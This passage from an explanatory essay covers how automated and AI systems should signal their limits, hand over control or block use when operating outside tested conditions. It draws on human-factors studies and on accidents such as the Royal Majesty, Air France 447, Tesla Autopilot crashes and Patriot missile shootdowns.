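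*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports both outcomes from a single experiment. The 135 participants identified objects in 192 distorted pictures, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers. One classifier was much worse than people at the task, one was about as good and one was better. Half of the participants saw only the classifier's top answer. The others saw its confidence in each possible answer, shown as a shade of green.

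Showing the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best classifier and 64% with the worst. People also changed their answers more often when they saw the worst classifier's confidence, and less often when they saw the best one's.

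The worst classifier also had the least accurate confidence figures, so Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not tell whether poor accuracy or poor calibration caused the harm. The green display also showed the classifier's alternative answers, which may have had a separate effect. A change in the environment can worsen accuracy and calibration together, so a display that helped an operator before the change could mislead her afterward. However, nobody in the experiment switched from a good classifier to a poor one.

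Knowledge of the subject can change how people use an AI's probabilities. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures. Alone, they were right 36% of the time. They reached 52% with the AI's ranked suggestions and 57% when they also saw its probabilities, close to the AI's 59%. The probabilities made people more accurate without making them significantly more confident, and people who knew more about the subject were appropriately less confident when they saw the probabilities. Participants generally knew animals better than plants. Those who saw the probabilities scored 63% on animals, compared with the AI's 62%, and 53% on plants, compared with the AI's 58%.

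Calibrating the figures does not guarantee that people will act on them as intended. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues compared five versions of a rain forecast, each with 30 participants. For 20 days, participants saw a chance of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Standard calibration cut the forecast's average calibration error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, but this alone did not bring people's decisions closely into line with the forecast. Decisions correlated most strongly with the forecast when the researchers further adjusted the calibrated figures. A second experiment, on approving loans, gave a similar result.

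The adjustment comes from *prospect theory*, an account of how people respond to risk. It holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The perceived value of a probability *p* is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

An earlier estimate put γ at 0.71 for people in the US. At that value, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The screen would have to show about 97% to make a reader respond as if the chance were 90%. Nizri and colleagues applied an approximate version of this correction to every forecast.

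Their result supports testing how people respond to a figure as well as whether it is accurate, but the correction carries risks for operators. It raises high figures, so if a change of environment has already made the model overconfident, the display will overstate its reliability even more. An operator who keeps her own tally will also find that "97%" answers are right only 90% of the time. A stronger correlation with the forecast helps only while the forecast is good. Participants' stated trust did not differ between the versions, which is a reason to judge a display by how operators use it.

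A simpler signal may be easier to act on. In a randomised experiment by Ruru Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions when they saw the AI's risk score as a coarse category than when they saw the continuous score or had no AI. The researchers had used theory to choose the cut-off. For an operator with only two options, such as accepting a result or checking it, a display reading "check this one" may be more useful than "confidence 73%". But a cut-off chosen at one site can be wrong at the next, as with the sepsis model.

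### A continuous display of the margin

An operator who sees a limit approaching can prepare for it. In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007), Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display of these limits in a driving simulator. Adaptive cruise control holds a set distance from the car ahead, but its braking is limited and its sensor can fail in rain. Their display used one changing shape to show the time gap to the car ahead, the time to a collision and how fast the gap was closing, so a driver could see the situation developing without reading three separate numbers.

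In traffic, drivers with the display relied on the cruise control more appropriately and often switched it off before it reached its limit. When they had to brake harder than the system could, none of them crashed, and they braked faster and more consistently than drivers without the display. Seppelt and Lee presented continuous information as a promising alternative to warning drivers only when a crash is imminent.

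The braking limit suits this design because it is known in advance and a car can constantly measure how close it is to the limit. The hypothetical weld inspector could show its margin in the same way, as the difference between the image's brightness and the lowest tested level. A language model summarising a legal document has no comparable scale. Designers could show an out-of-distribution score, but its units mean little to an operator, and a model may fail well before the score becomes extreme or keep working long after. They would need to relate the score to something measured, such as "on images this unusual, the system was right 74% of the time".

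Where a display gets its margin data matters as much as how it draws the margin. A failing sensor can put the system in trouble and also make the display show a comfortable margin. The *Royal Majesty*'s map placed the ship within 200 metres of its track because the map and the autopilot relied on the same bad position. An independent measurement would have shown a growing error. Even without one, the display could have shown the time since the last satellite fix, and an officer who knew the wind could have used it to estimate how far the ship might have drifted.

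### Explanations of the output

An explanation of a model's output can expose a limit that nobody programmed a monitor to find. If a map of the pixels that most influenced a skin lesion model highlights a ruler beside the lesion, a dermatologist has reason to reject the result even if the model's confidence is high. This only helps if she looks at the map, understands it and knows what the model should have used.

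Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 review and meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. Nizri and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020), in which confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust but explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect. The confidence figures did not improve the final decisions by themselves, because people also needed to know something that could make up for the model's errors.

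Operators may also ignore explanations. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction system that displayed a gallery of the most similar past patients. The experts who helped build the system liked this feature, but a wider group of users neither used it nor saw its value. Some clinicians also trusted predictions that the development team knew were wrong. These are the team's own observations, reported without numbers, but they suggest a problem with testing explanations on the people who designed them.

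An explanation is more likely to help when it is short and points to something the operator can check. A ship's officer who read "Position calculated from compass and speed only" would have known what was missing and which other instrument to consult. An explanation like this is part of a warning, and most of the benefit of explanations when the environment changes may come from using them this way.

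### False alarms and habituation

Warnings can lose their effect because they are often wrong or because they are frequent. *Habituation* is the decline in a person's response to something that keeps recurring, and it can happen even if every warning is true. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the effects of false alarms and misses in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). They gave 32 students a tracking task and a set of gauges to watch, with an automated aid that reported faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms affected both how the students responded to alarms and how much they relied on the aid when it was silent, whereas misses seemed to affect only their reliance.

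Repeated alerts are a familiar problem in hospitals and clinics. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined how primary-care clinicians responded to on-screen reminders. Acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during a visit, and fell further as the share of repeats rose. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may differ in other ways, but it suggests that designers should remove repeats before they try to make the remaining alerts more noticeable.

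People also silence alarms that annoy them. The *Royal Majesty* had a shallow-water alarm, which the crew normally set to 3 metres below the keel. In harbour they set it to 0 to stop it sounding constantly, and on this voyage nobody changed it back. According to the NTSB, the alarm at its usual setting could have warned the second officer perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding. If the alarm had reset itself when the ship left harbour, or if a visible sign had shown that it was off, the crew would not have had to rely on memory to change it back.

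A low proportion of true alarms does not always make a warning useless. Suppose a check takes time *C* and always catches an error, an uncaught error costs time *L*, and a share *q* of the flagged outputs are wrong. Checking the flagged cases saves time whenever

q × L > C

In the earlier example, a monitor raises 68 alarms per 1,000 cases, and only 19 are true. Suppose the system is wrong in half of the cases outside its operating envelope and 5% of those inside it. Then about 12 of the 68 flagged outputs, or 18%, will be wrong. If a check again takes five minutes and an uncaught error an hour, checking a flagged output saves an average of ten and a half minutes, before subtracting the time spent on the check. Checking an output without a flag saves only three.

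The operator should therefore check every flagged case, even though she will find nothing wrong in 56 of the 68. She is unlikely to keep checking unless she knows to expect this. Checking would not be worthwhile with a weaker monitor that caught only 10% of the outside cases, because about 7% of the flagged outputs would be wrong and a five-minute check would save about four minutes on average. Designers can do this calculation for a new site before they decide whether to show a warning.

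### Why the results conflict

Many of the disagreements between these studies come from differences in how well the signal identified the system's errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues gave people warnings tied closely to the cases that needed a larger correction, and these worked well. In the income experiment, the confidence figure identified half of the errors, and people gained a few percentage points. The worst image classifier's confidence figures were poor and made people less accurate. No experiment here varied only the signal's accuracy, so this is a comparison across quite different tasks. But the pattern makes sense, because a display can only pass on information that the monitor or model has.

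People's own skill also matters, because those who can do the task themselves have an alternative when the display signals that they should doubt the system. In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, people could apply the criteria themselves, so even a general warning helped. A lay user who learns that an AI is unreliable on blurred pictures of moles still cannot tell whether the mole is dangerous. A useful warning for her has to include another course of action, such as retaking the picture or seeing a doctor.

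Whether a display helps or harms can depend on whether people already rely on the AI too little or too much. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022, cited by Nizri and colleagues) found that an AI that overstated its confidence could improve people's final accuracy. That can happen when the advice is good and people use too little of it. The same exaggeration would do harm where people already accept too much advice. Operators whose system has just left its operating envelope are more likely to accept too much, because they learned to trust the system when it worked better.

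Ventura and colleagues measured ratings of trust, Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between forecasts and actions, and Behzad and colleagues measured correct decisions. A display can improve one of these without improving the others. Most participants in these studies were members of the public who spent less than an hour on the task, so the experiments provide little evidence about habituation over months of professional use. The accident and the clinicians' reminders provide more relevant evidence about habituation, though it is less controlled.

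### What to show, when and how prominently

The evidence supports matching the display to the operator's situation, with strong signals kept for the times when she has something to do:

| Situation | What to show | How prominently |
|---|---|---|
| Well inside the tested conditions | The system's current mode and, if measurable, its margin | Next to the output, without sound |
| Approaching a known limit | The shrinking margin and the condition responsible | A visible change, with at most one brief sound |
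| An unusual case that can wait | A warning, the reason and a suggested check | On the case itself, until the operator responds |
| Outside the limits, with harm possible soon | The loss of capability and the action required | At the operator's main position, with a sound that continues until she responds |
| Monitor broken or unable to tell | "Limits unknown", and the last time they were known | As prominently as being outside the limits |

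The last row matters because operators tend to assume that no alarm means no problem. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers assumed the GPS was working because the autopilot alarm had not sounded, but the alarm could not detect the fault. A display should distinguish "checked and inside the limits" from "not checked". If the monitor misses many cases, even "checked and inside the limits" is too strong, and a list of what the monitor checks would be more accurate.

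The warning should appear where the operator is already looking. After the accident, the NTSB recommended critical alarms that sound continuously until someone silences them, and equipment status that officers could see from the main console. A hospital could likewise place a warning beside the risk score instead of on a separate page about the model. Continuous alarms should be rare, because if designers used them for every unusual input, staff would soon find a way to turn them off.

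When the monitor detects a case outside the envelope, the display should hide the ordinary confidence figure or replace it with one measured under similar conditions. If "95%" stays beside a warning, the operator has to decide which to believe. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that, if their explanation of the poor classifier's results is right, badly calibrated confidence figures should be withheld. For a system that has just moved, this would mean hiding the figures until the silent trial has shown how often they are correct at the new site.

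A standing notice is still useful as a reference and is the only protection against limits that no monitor can detect. It should state the error rate at the current site and the conditions that raise it, for example, "Wrong on about 1 in 4 images from the new scanner. Compare with the previous scan." A general reminder that AI can make mistakes gave some protection in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, but operators can't learn from it that anything has changed, because it is as true before a move as after.

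## Warning in time, handing over control and blocking use

A *handover* is the transfer of control or judgement from the system to the operator. On the *Royal Majesty*, a good alarm could have prompted a handover more than a day before the grounding. A driver may have only a few seconds to take over, and even a clear and correct warning is useless if it comes too late for her to act. Designers therefore have to time the warning by working backwards from the last moment when she can still prevent the harm.

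### A time budget for the handover

Suppose a driver-assistance system is controlling a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a stopped lorry comes within range of its cameras. The system takes 1 second to detect the lorry and sound an alert, the driver takes 3 seconds to take over, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². If *v* is the speed, *t₁* the detection time, *t₂* the takeover time and *a* the braking rate, the car needs a distance of

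d = v(t₁ + t₂) + v² / 2a

This comes to 30 + 90 + 75 = 195 metres. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, and a deployer would replace them with measured ones.

Now suppose fog cuts the cameras' range to 90 metres. The car travels 30 metres before the alert sounds and hits the lorry two seconds later, a second before the driver would have started to brake. Even if she took over instantly, she would need 75 metres to stop and have only 60, so a louder alert would not prevent the crash.

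The fog itself therefore has to trigger the alert. If the cameras' range shrinks by 20 metres every second, and the driver should be in control before it drops below 195 metres, the system must start to respond at 275 metres. If the fog arrives too suddenly for that, the car has to slow to about 60 km/h, the highest speed at which the whole sequence fits into 90 metres.

| Who brakes | Distance needed at 108 km/h | Highest speed for a stop within 90 m |
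|---|---|---|
| Driver who takes over in 3 s | 195 m | 60 km/h |
| Driver who takes over in 8 s | 345 m | 33 km/h |
| The car, as soon as it detects the lorry | 105 m | 99 km/h |

Automatic braking shortens the stopping distance most, but only if the system can recognise a lorry in fog. The car still needs to slow down if the driver takes over. A driver who is already in control, sees no farther than the cameras and reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop within 90 metres only from about 90 km/h or less.

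### How long drivers take

The 3 seconds in the example is close to the average in experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, measured from the alert or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

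Drivers took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone, and a car at 30 m/s travels about 40 metres in that time. They also took longer when they had more time available, presumably because they used it to check the mirrors or adjust their position. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though few studies made that comparison.

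Practice also made a large difference, with drivers taking over about a second faster the second time. Most of the studies put each participant through more than one condition, so many of the measured times come from people who had just practised. A driver whose car reaches an unfamiliar limit on an ordinary journey may be taking over for the first time in months.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. A fast response can also be dangerous, since some drivers under time pressure braked or steered unsafely.

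*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a later review of 100 articles, cites an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a few very high values, about one driver in 20 took more than 7.8 seconds. These drivers faced no immediate danger, so some probably took their time. But a designer who assumed 3 seconds would have given many of them too little time in an emergency.

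Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time, so that drivers still have time to manoeuvre once they have control. In the studies they examined, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds between the alert and the limit. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels about 260 metres in that combined time, compared with the 165 metres between alert and lorry in the first example. The average buffer is a rough guide, because researchers could recommend only the budgets they had tested, and several tested just two.

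Very early alerts also have a drawback, because drivers who see nothing wrong may take them for false alarms and ignore them. Liang and colleagues therefore favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the traffic, using predictions from road sensors, the steering wheel and cameras that watch the driver. This could help at a planned limit, such as the end of a mapped motorway. When fog appears without notice, the system cannot choose a longer budget, but it can slow the car or stop the driver from taking her hands off the wheel in conditions where she might have to act quickly.

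### Air France 447

Most of these experiments measure the time until the operator first acts, but on Air France 447 the pilots took control quickly and still lost the aircraft.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes the accident in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer matched, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and one of the two co-pilots responded, "I have the controls."

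The same bad readings changed how the aircraft would respond to the co-pilot. Under *normal law*, the usual set of flight-control rules, the A330's computers prevent a pilot from stalling it, which means raising the nose so far relative to the airflow that the wings lose much of their lift. Just as the co-pilot received control, the computers switched to a version of *alternate law* that had no protection against flying too fast or too slowly, so he could make mistakes that the aircraft would normally have prevented.

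He raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but in less than a minute the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly under control. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned.

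Several features of the handover made the situation harder to understand:

- The screens listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law, but no message identified the conflicting airspeeds as the cause.
- The *flight director*, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and then returned by itself. At times it directed him to raise the nose.
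- When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings needed for the stall warning. The warning therefore stopped deep in the stall and came back when he lowered the nose, which was the correct action. At least twice he appears to have responded by raising it again.

BEA thinks the co-pilot may not have fully understood the change of law, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. He may also have thought it was flying too fast. The other co-pilot had read out the words "alternate law protections", so the information reached the cockpit. But a pilot struggling to control an aircraft has little time to work out what such a message means for his next movement.

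The designers could not have left the stall protection on, because the computers had rejected the air data from all three sources. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight path, so the design did not make a crash inevitable. Even in alternate law, the aircraft would have stayed nearly level if the pilot had made no nose-up or nose-down inputs. A safer handover would have made that option obvious by first telling the crew that the airspeed was unreliable and the stall protection was gone, and then telling them to hold pitch and thrust steady.

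A time budget should therefore include the time an operator needs to understand what has changed. When control and protection change together, practice with the system in its normal state may prepare an operator poorly for the first few seconds after the change.

### Three designs for the limit

Designers can have the system warn the operator and hand over control, have it switch to a fallback, or block its use outside the conditions it was designed for. A *fallback* is what the system does by itself when it can no longer work and the operator has not taken over.

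| Design | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warn and hand over | An operator with enough time, information and skill | She responds too late or does the wrong thing |
| Fall back automatically | A safe action that still works outside the envelope | The action creates a new danger, such as a car stopped in fast traffic |
| Refuse to operate | A limit that the system can recognise before anyone depends on it | It withholds help that would have been useful |

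Handing over control is often the easiest choice for the designer. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, Igor Cherepinsky, then head of autonomy at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted that "when we don't know how to do something, we just hand the control back", even if the person has no chance of success. He preferred a computer that keeps watching the pilot and, in a crisis, returns a task only when the pilot is ready for it. That requires a good fallback that can keep the aircraft flying safely in the meantime.

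Stopping is not always safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, from the manoeuvre that gets the vehicle there. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on a city street, and found this unsafe under their assumptions about following traffic. To choose a better place to stop, a car has to perceive its surroundings, which it may no longer be able to do.

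Handing control to a remote operator can also fail. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its design domain and calls a remote driver to guide it through. If the connection then fails, the remote driver cannot control the car, and the car's own system was not designed to drive there. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the connection, using equipment built for that purpose. The proposal is still a concept, illustrated by an example, but its logic applies to any fallback, because a system should not enter conditions from which it has no safe way out.

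Ship operators usually have more time to take over, but they also need more. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment which suggests that takeover on highly automated inland vessels will take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. A survey about merchant ships put the time needed in minutes. In another study they cite, operators did worse supervising three vessels than one, and the outcome also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. A company that assigns more ships to each remote operator may therefore also need to give them more time to respond.

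A draft code from the International Maritime Organization, which Christensen and colleagues used as a design requirement, requires a ship that leaves its operating envelope to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who can take control at any time. Their system uses a model that interprets images to choose one cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths over open water, or to hold position. On 40 harbour scenes, it chose better than simple rules based only on distance and direction. Models that answered in under 10 seconds, the time a boat at 10 knots takes to travel about 50 metres, retained most of the slower models' scene understanding. Christensen and colleagues also tested the full sequence of alert, manoeuvre and human takeover on the water, but only in a single run, which cannot show how often the model would choose badly.

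### The case for blocking

Both a warning and a fallback depend on the system detecting that something is wrong. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system drove into a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. According to Breaking Defense, the car apparently could not distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky. Neither the car nor Brown braked, and the system did not hand over control because it had not recognised the danger.

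The road was also visibly outside Autopilot's limits, because it had junctions and Tesla had designed the system for motorways without crossing traffic. In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It found that Brown had relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods, contrary to the company's own guidance.

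Much of this recommendation's appeal is the extra time it gives. At 30 m/s, a system that detects a lorry 90 metres ahead has 3 seconds to respond, while a system with a map can identify a junction 2 kilometres ahead and have more than a minute to hand over control or slow down. The system with a map also does not need to recognise the lorry or rely on the driver to notice that the type of road has changed.

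A map limit also depends less on the driver's vigilance, which tends to decline after a long run of success. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst quoted by Breaking Defense, says only "the illusion of human judgment" remains when a driver has stopped paying attention.

Some manufacturers use maps to limit where their systems work. General Motors' Super Cruise works only on roads the company has mapped, and Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on approved stretches of motorway. These limits restrict the type of road but not everything that can happen on it, so drivers still have to watch the road. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia at night, killing three people.

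Tesla rejected the NTSB's approach, telling the agency that such limits did not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where the system is suitable. This division of responsibility is reasonable if drivers know the limits and keep watching. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot again drove under a lorry crossing a road with junctions, this time in Delray Beach, Florida. The fatal crash gave reason to doubt that drivers meet those conditions, and the NTSB repeated its recommendation.

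### More prompts instead of a block

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US after NHTSA raised concerns that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update made visual alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention, including on roads outside Autopilot's intended use. It could also suspend use by drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update mostly strengthened warnings and did not restrict the steering feature to the motorways it was designed for.

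NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part. Of the 467 crashes it could assess, 211 were frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the impact or make it less severe. Many of these drivers were not watching, and the alert had not necessarily come too late.

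Most of that evidence predates the update, so it is better evidence that the problem existed than that the remedy failed. But on the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. By May it had identified 20 crashes in updated cars. Nobody can tell from that count whether the prompts reduced the risk without knowing how far the updated cars had travelled.

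### The case against blocking

A block prevents good uses along with bad ones. A hospital could hide Epic's sepsis scores until a patient's blood count arrives, because the scores are unreliable without one. But some of the hidden scores might have helped a doctor notice a case that developed before then. The hospital would need to compare those lost detections with the harm from false reassurance.

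Monitors can also block use when they shouldn't. The monitor in the earlier example flags 68 of every 1,000 cases, but 49 of these are inside the operating envelope. In those 49 cases, a warning leads to an unnecessary check, whereas a block stops the operator from using the system in conditions it was tested for. A map limit makes fewer mistakes of this kind because it is much easier to establish the type of road than whether an image is unusual.

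Whether a warning or a block is better depends partly on how often operators ignore the warning. With the same monitor, a check takes five minutes and about 18% of flagged outputs are wrong. Suppose that doing the task without the system takes 20 minutes. If an uncaught error wastes an hour, ignoring a flag wastes about 11 minutes on average, so a warning loses less time than a block even if nobody checks. If an uncaught error wastes ten hours, ignoring a flag wastes about 108 minutes, and the block loses less time once operators skip more than about one check in seven. The calculation supports blocking where errors are severe and operators rarely respond to warnings, as long as they have another way to do the task.

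In an emergency, operators may have no alternative to the AI system. A clinic without a specialist might prefer a doubtful reading to none, and an air-defence crew might face an attack in conditions nobody had tested. Blocking the system mid-task also causes the sudden handover that the block was meant to avoid. A car should refuse to start automated driving in thick fog, but if fog arrives when it is already driving itself on the motorway, it needs to slow down and get the driver ready to take over before automated driving switches off.

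Designers can allow an override for such cases. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes temporary interventions that end after a set time or event. The system then returns to its usual state, so nobody has to remember to switch it back. An override that expired this way would avoid what happened on the *Royal Majesty*, where the shallow-water alarm stayed disabled after the ship left harbour. The deployer could also record each override, since frequent use would suggest that the limit is wrong or that operators are evading it.

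The operator must also know what will happen when she lifts the block. During the 2003 Iraq war, after a Patriot battery had shot down a British aircraft, the US Army stopped its Patriots from firing automatically. According to Breaking Defense, crews left the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered them to bring the launchers "to ready", meaning to prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired at once and killed a US Navy pilot. The commander had not realised that taking the launchers off standby, the only block on automatic fire, would authorise a launch.

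## Training operators for the new environment

The launch that killed the Navy pilot was the second Patriot launch to shoot down a friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. On 23 March, a Patriot missile had destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery but hurt nobody.

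During the 30-day campaign, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the defence against missiles a substantial success. But it found the Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for a sky with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Army had taught crews to trust the software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack.

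The effect resembles moving a disease detector from a specialist clinic to a screening programme. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. At that rate, an exercise with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights would produce a mistaken shootdown only about once in 41 runs, and a crew would learn that nearly everything the system fired at was a missile. In Iraq, only nine of the 11 targets were missiles. The exercise figures are only an illustration, because the real error rate depends on where aircraft fly and how well they identify themselves. The Board noted that *identification friend or foe*, in which aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

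### Expertise and supervision

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for decades when the Army asked his laboratory to study the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that the automatic mode's engagement rules were adapted from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the traffic is denser and easier to misidentify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off.

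That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in it. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble, but his warning had no effect.

He later concluded that crews must accept that the system is fallible and learn, by working through hard cases, which situations call for a closer look. Before 2003, training had consisted largely of drills, and crews qualified by carrying out the procedures correctly. An Army board of inquiry also criticised this training and objected to giving so lethal a system to crews "trained to such a limited standard".

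Hawley is more pessimistic about supervision. The general who requested the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people do this kind of work so badly that it may be unreasonable to ask them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He argues that with an inadequately trained crew, the system is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

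Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long people prepared for similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

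These times include both courses and work in the unit. The comparison shows that other organisations thought the job needed far longer training, but it contains no error rates, so it cannot show how many mistakes the extra time prevents. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either of the longer programmes is the right length.

After 2003, the Army changed its training to include incidents like those in Iraq and to teach trainees to question the system's identification of a target. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

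### AEGIS and the rival explanation

Like the Army's Patriot, the US Navy's AEGIS system tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without a human command. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the two systems to argue that an organisation can teach its people to trust automation too much. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. On an AEGIS ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a target, and the Navy's training puts the responsibility on them. Kahn and colleagues also report that in some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. If so, requiring human approval did not prevent mistakes by crews that had learned to approve the system's targets.

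A disaster also occurred under the Navy's approach. On 3 July 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. AEGIS correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, misread the data and reported that it was descending towards them. This differed from the Patriot failures, in which crews believed a system that was wrong.

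The comparison is weaker evidence about organisation than it first appears. One of its main pieces of evidence, a Navy manual warning that identification equipment may be faulty, dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown. The Navy spent more than a decade after the shootdown studying how to train crews as teams and for ambiguous situations, so some of its caution resulted from that failure. The manual also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if it does not answer and time is short, so a crew could fire on an aircraft because its transponder is broken. The machines also differ. AEGIS crews can switch on automatic functions individually, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Nobody has compared the number of mistakes with the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked.

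Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames the way the US military buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, contractors settle the requirements first and operators try the product near the end, when changes are expensive. An engineer who had used similar systems in combat asked for the AEGIS display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The display did not show this, so the *Vincennes* crew had to compare successive altitudes themselves during a fight. Tests of Patriot had also shown that it could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The fault remained, operators' training did not cover it, and Patriot misclassified the Tornado in this way.

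Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have made much difference, because the crews had little information and little time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The argument is persuasive for a target that looks like a missile on every available instrument, but less so for the Navy jet, because a crew can learn and rehearse what an order to bring the launchers to "ready" will do.

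Procurement also cannot explain a difference between the two services, since both systems came out of the waterfall process. It better explains why both crews had awkward equipment, while training and doctrine help explain how they used it. Hawley, whose evidence Ding uses, blames procurement as well as training and doctrine. For a deployer, the most useful detail in the dispute is that testers found a fault that trainers did not teach crews about. Correcting the fault would have been best, but trainers could have quickly told the crews about it.

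### Teaching the differences

Most of the material for training operators before a move should already exist. Comparing the new site with the list of tested conditions shows what is different, and the silent trial provides real examples of the system's mistakes.

The course can begin with the differences that affect the operator's decisions. At the hypothetical factory, inspectors would learn that parts can now sit further out of position than in any test, and that night-shift images are close to the darkest ones tested. Patriot crews needed to know how many friendly aircraft would be in range and how often those aircraft failed to identify themselves. Hawley and colleagues, drawing on Lee and See, recommend teaching how reliable the system should be, what causes it to fail, and how the situation affects those causes, which is the part that changes when the system moves to a new environment.

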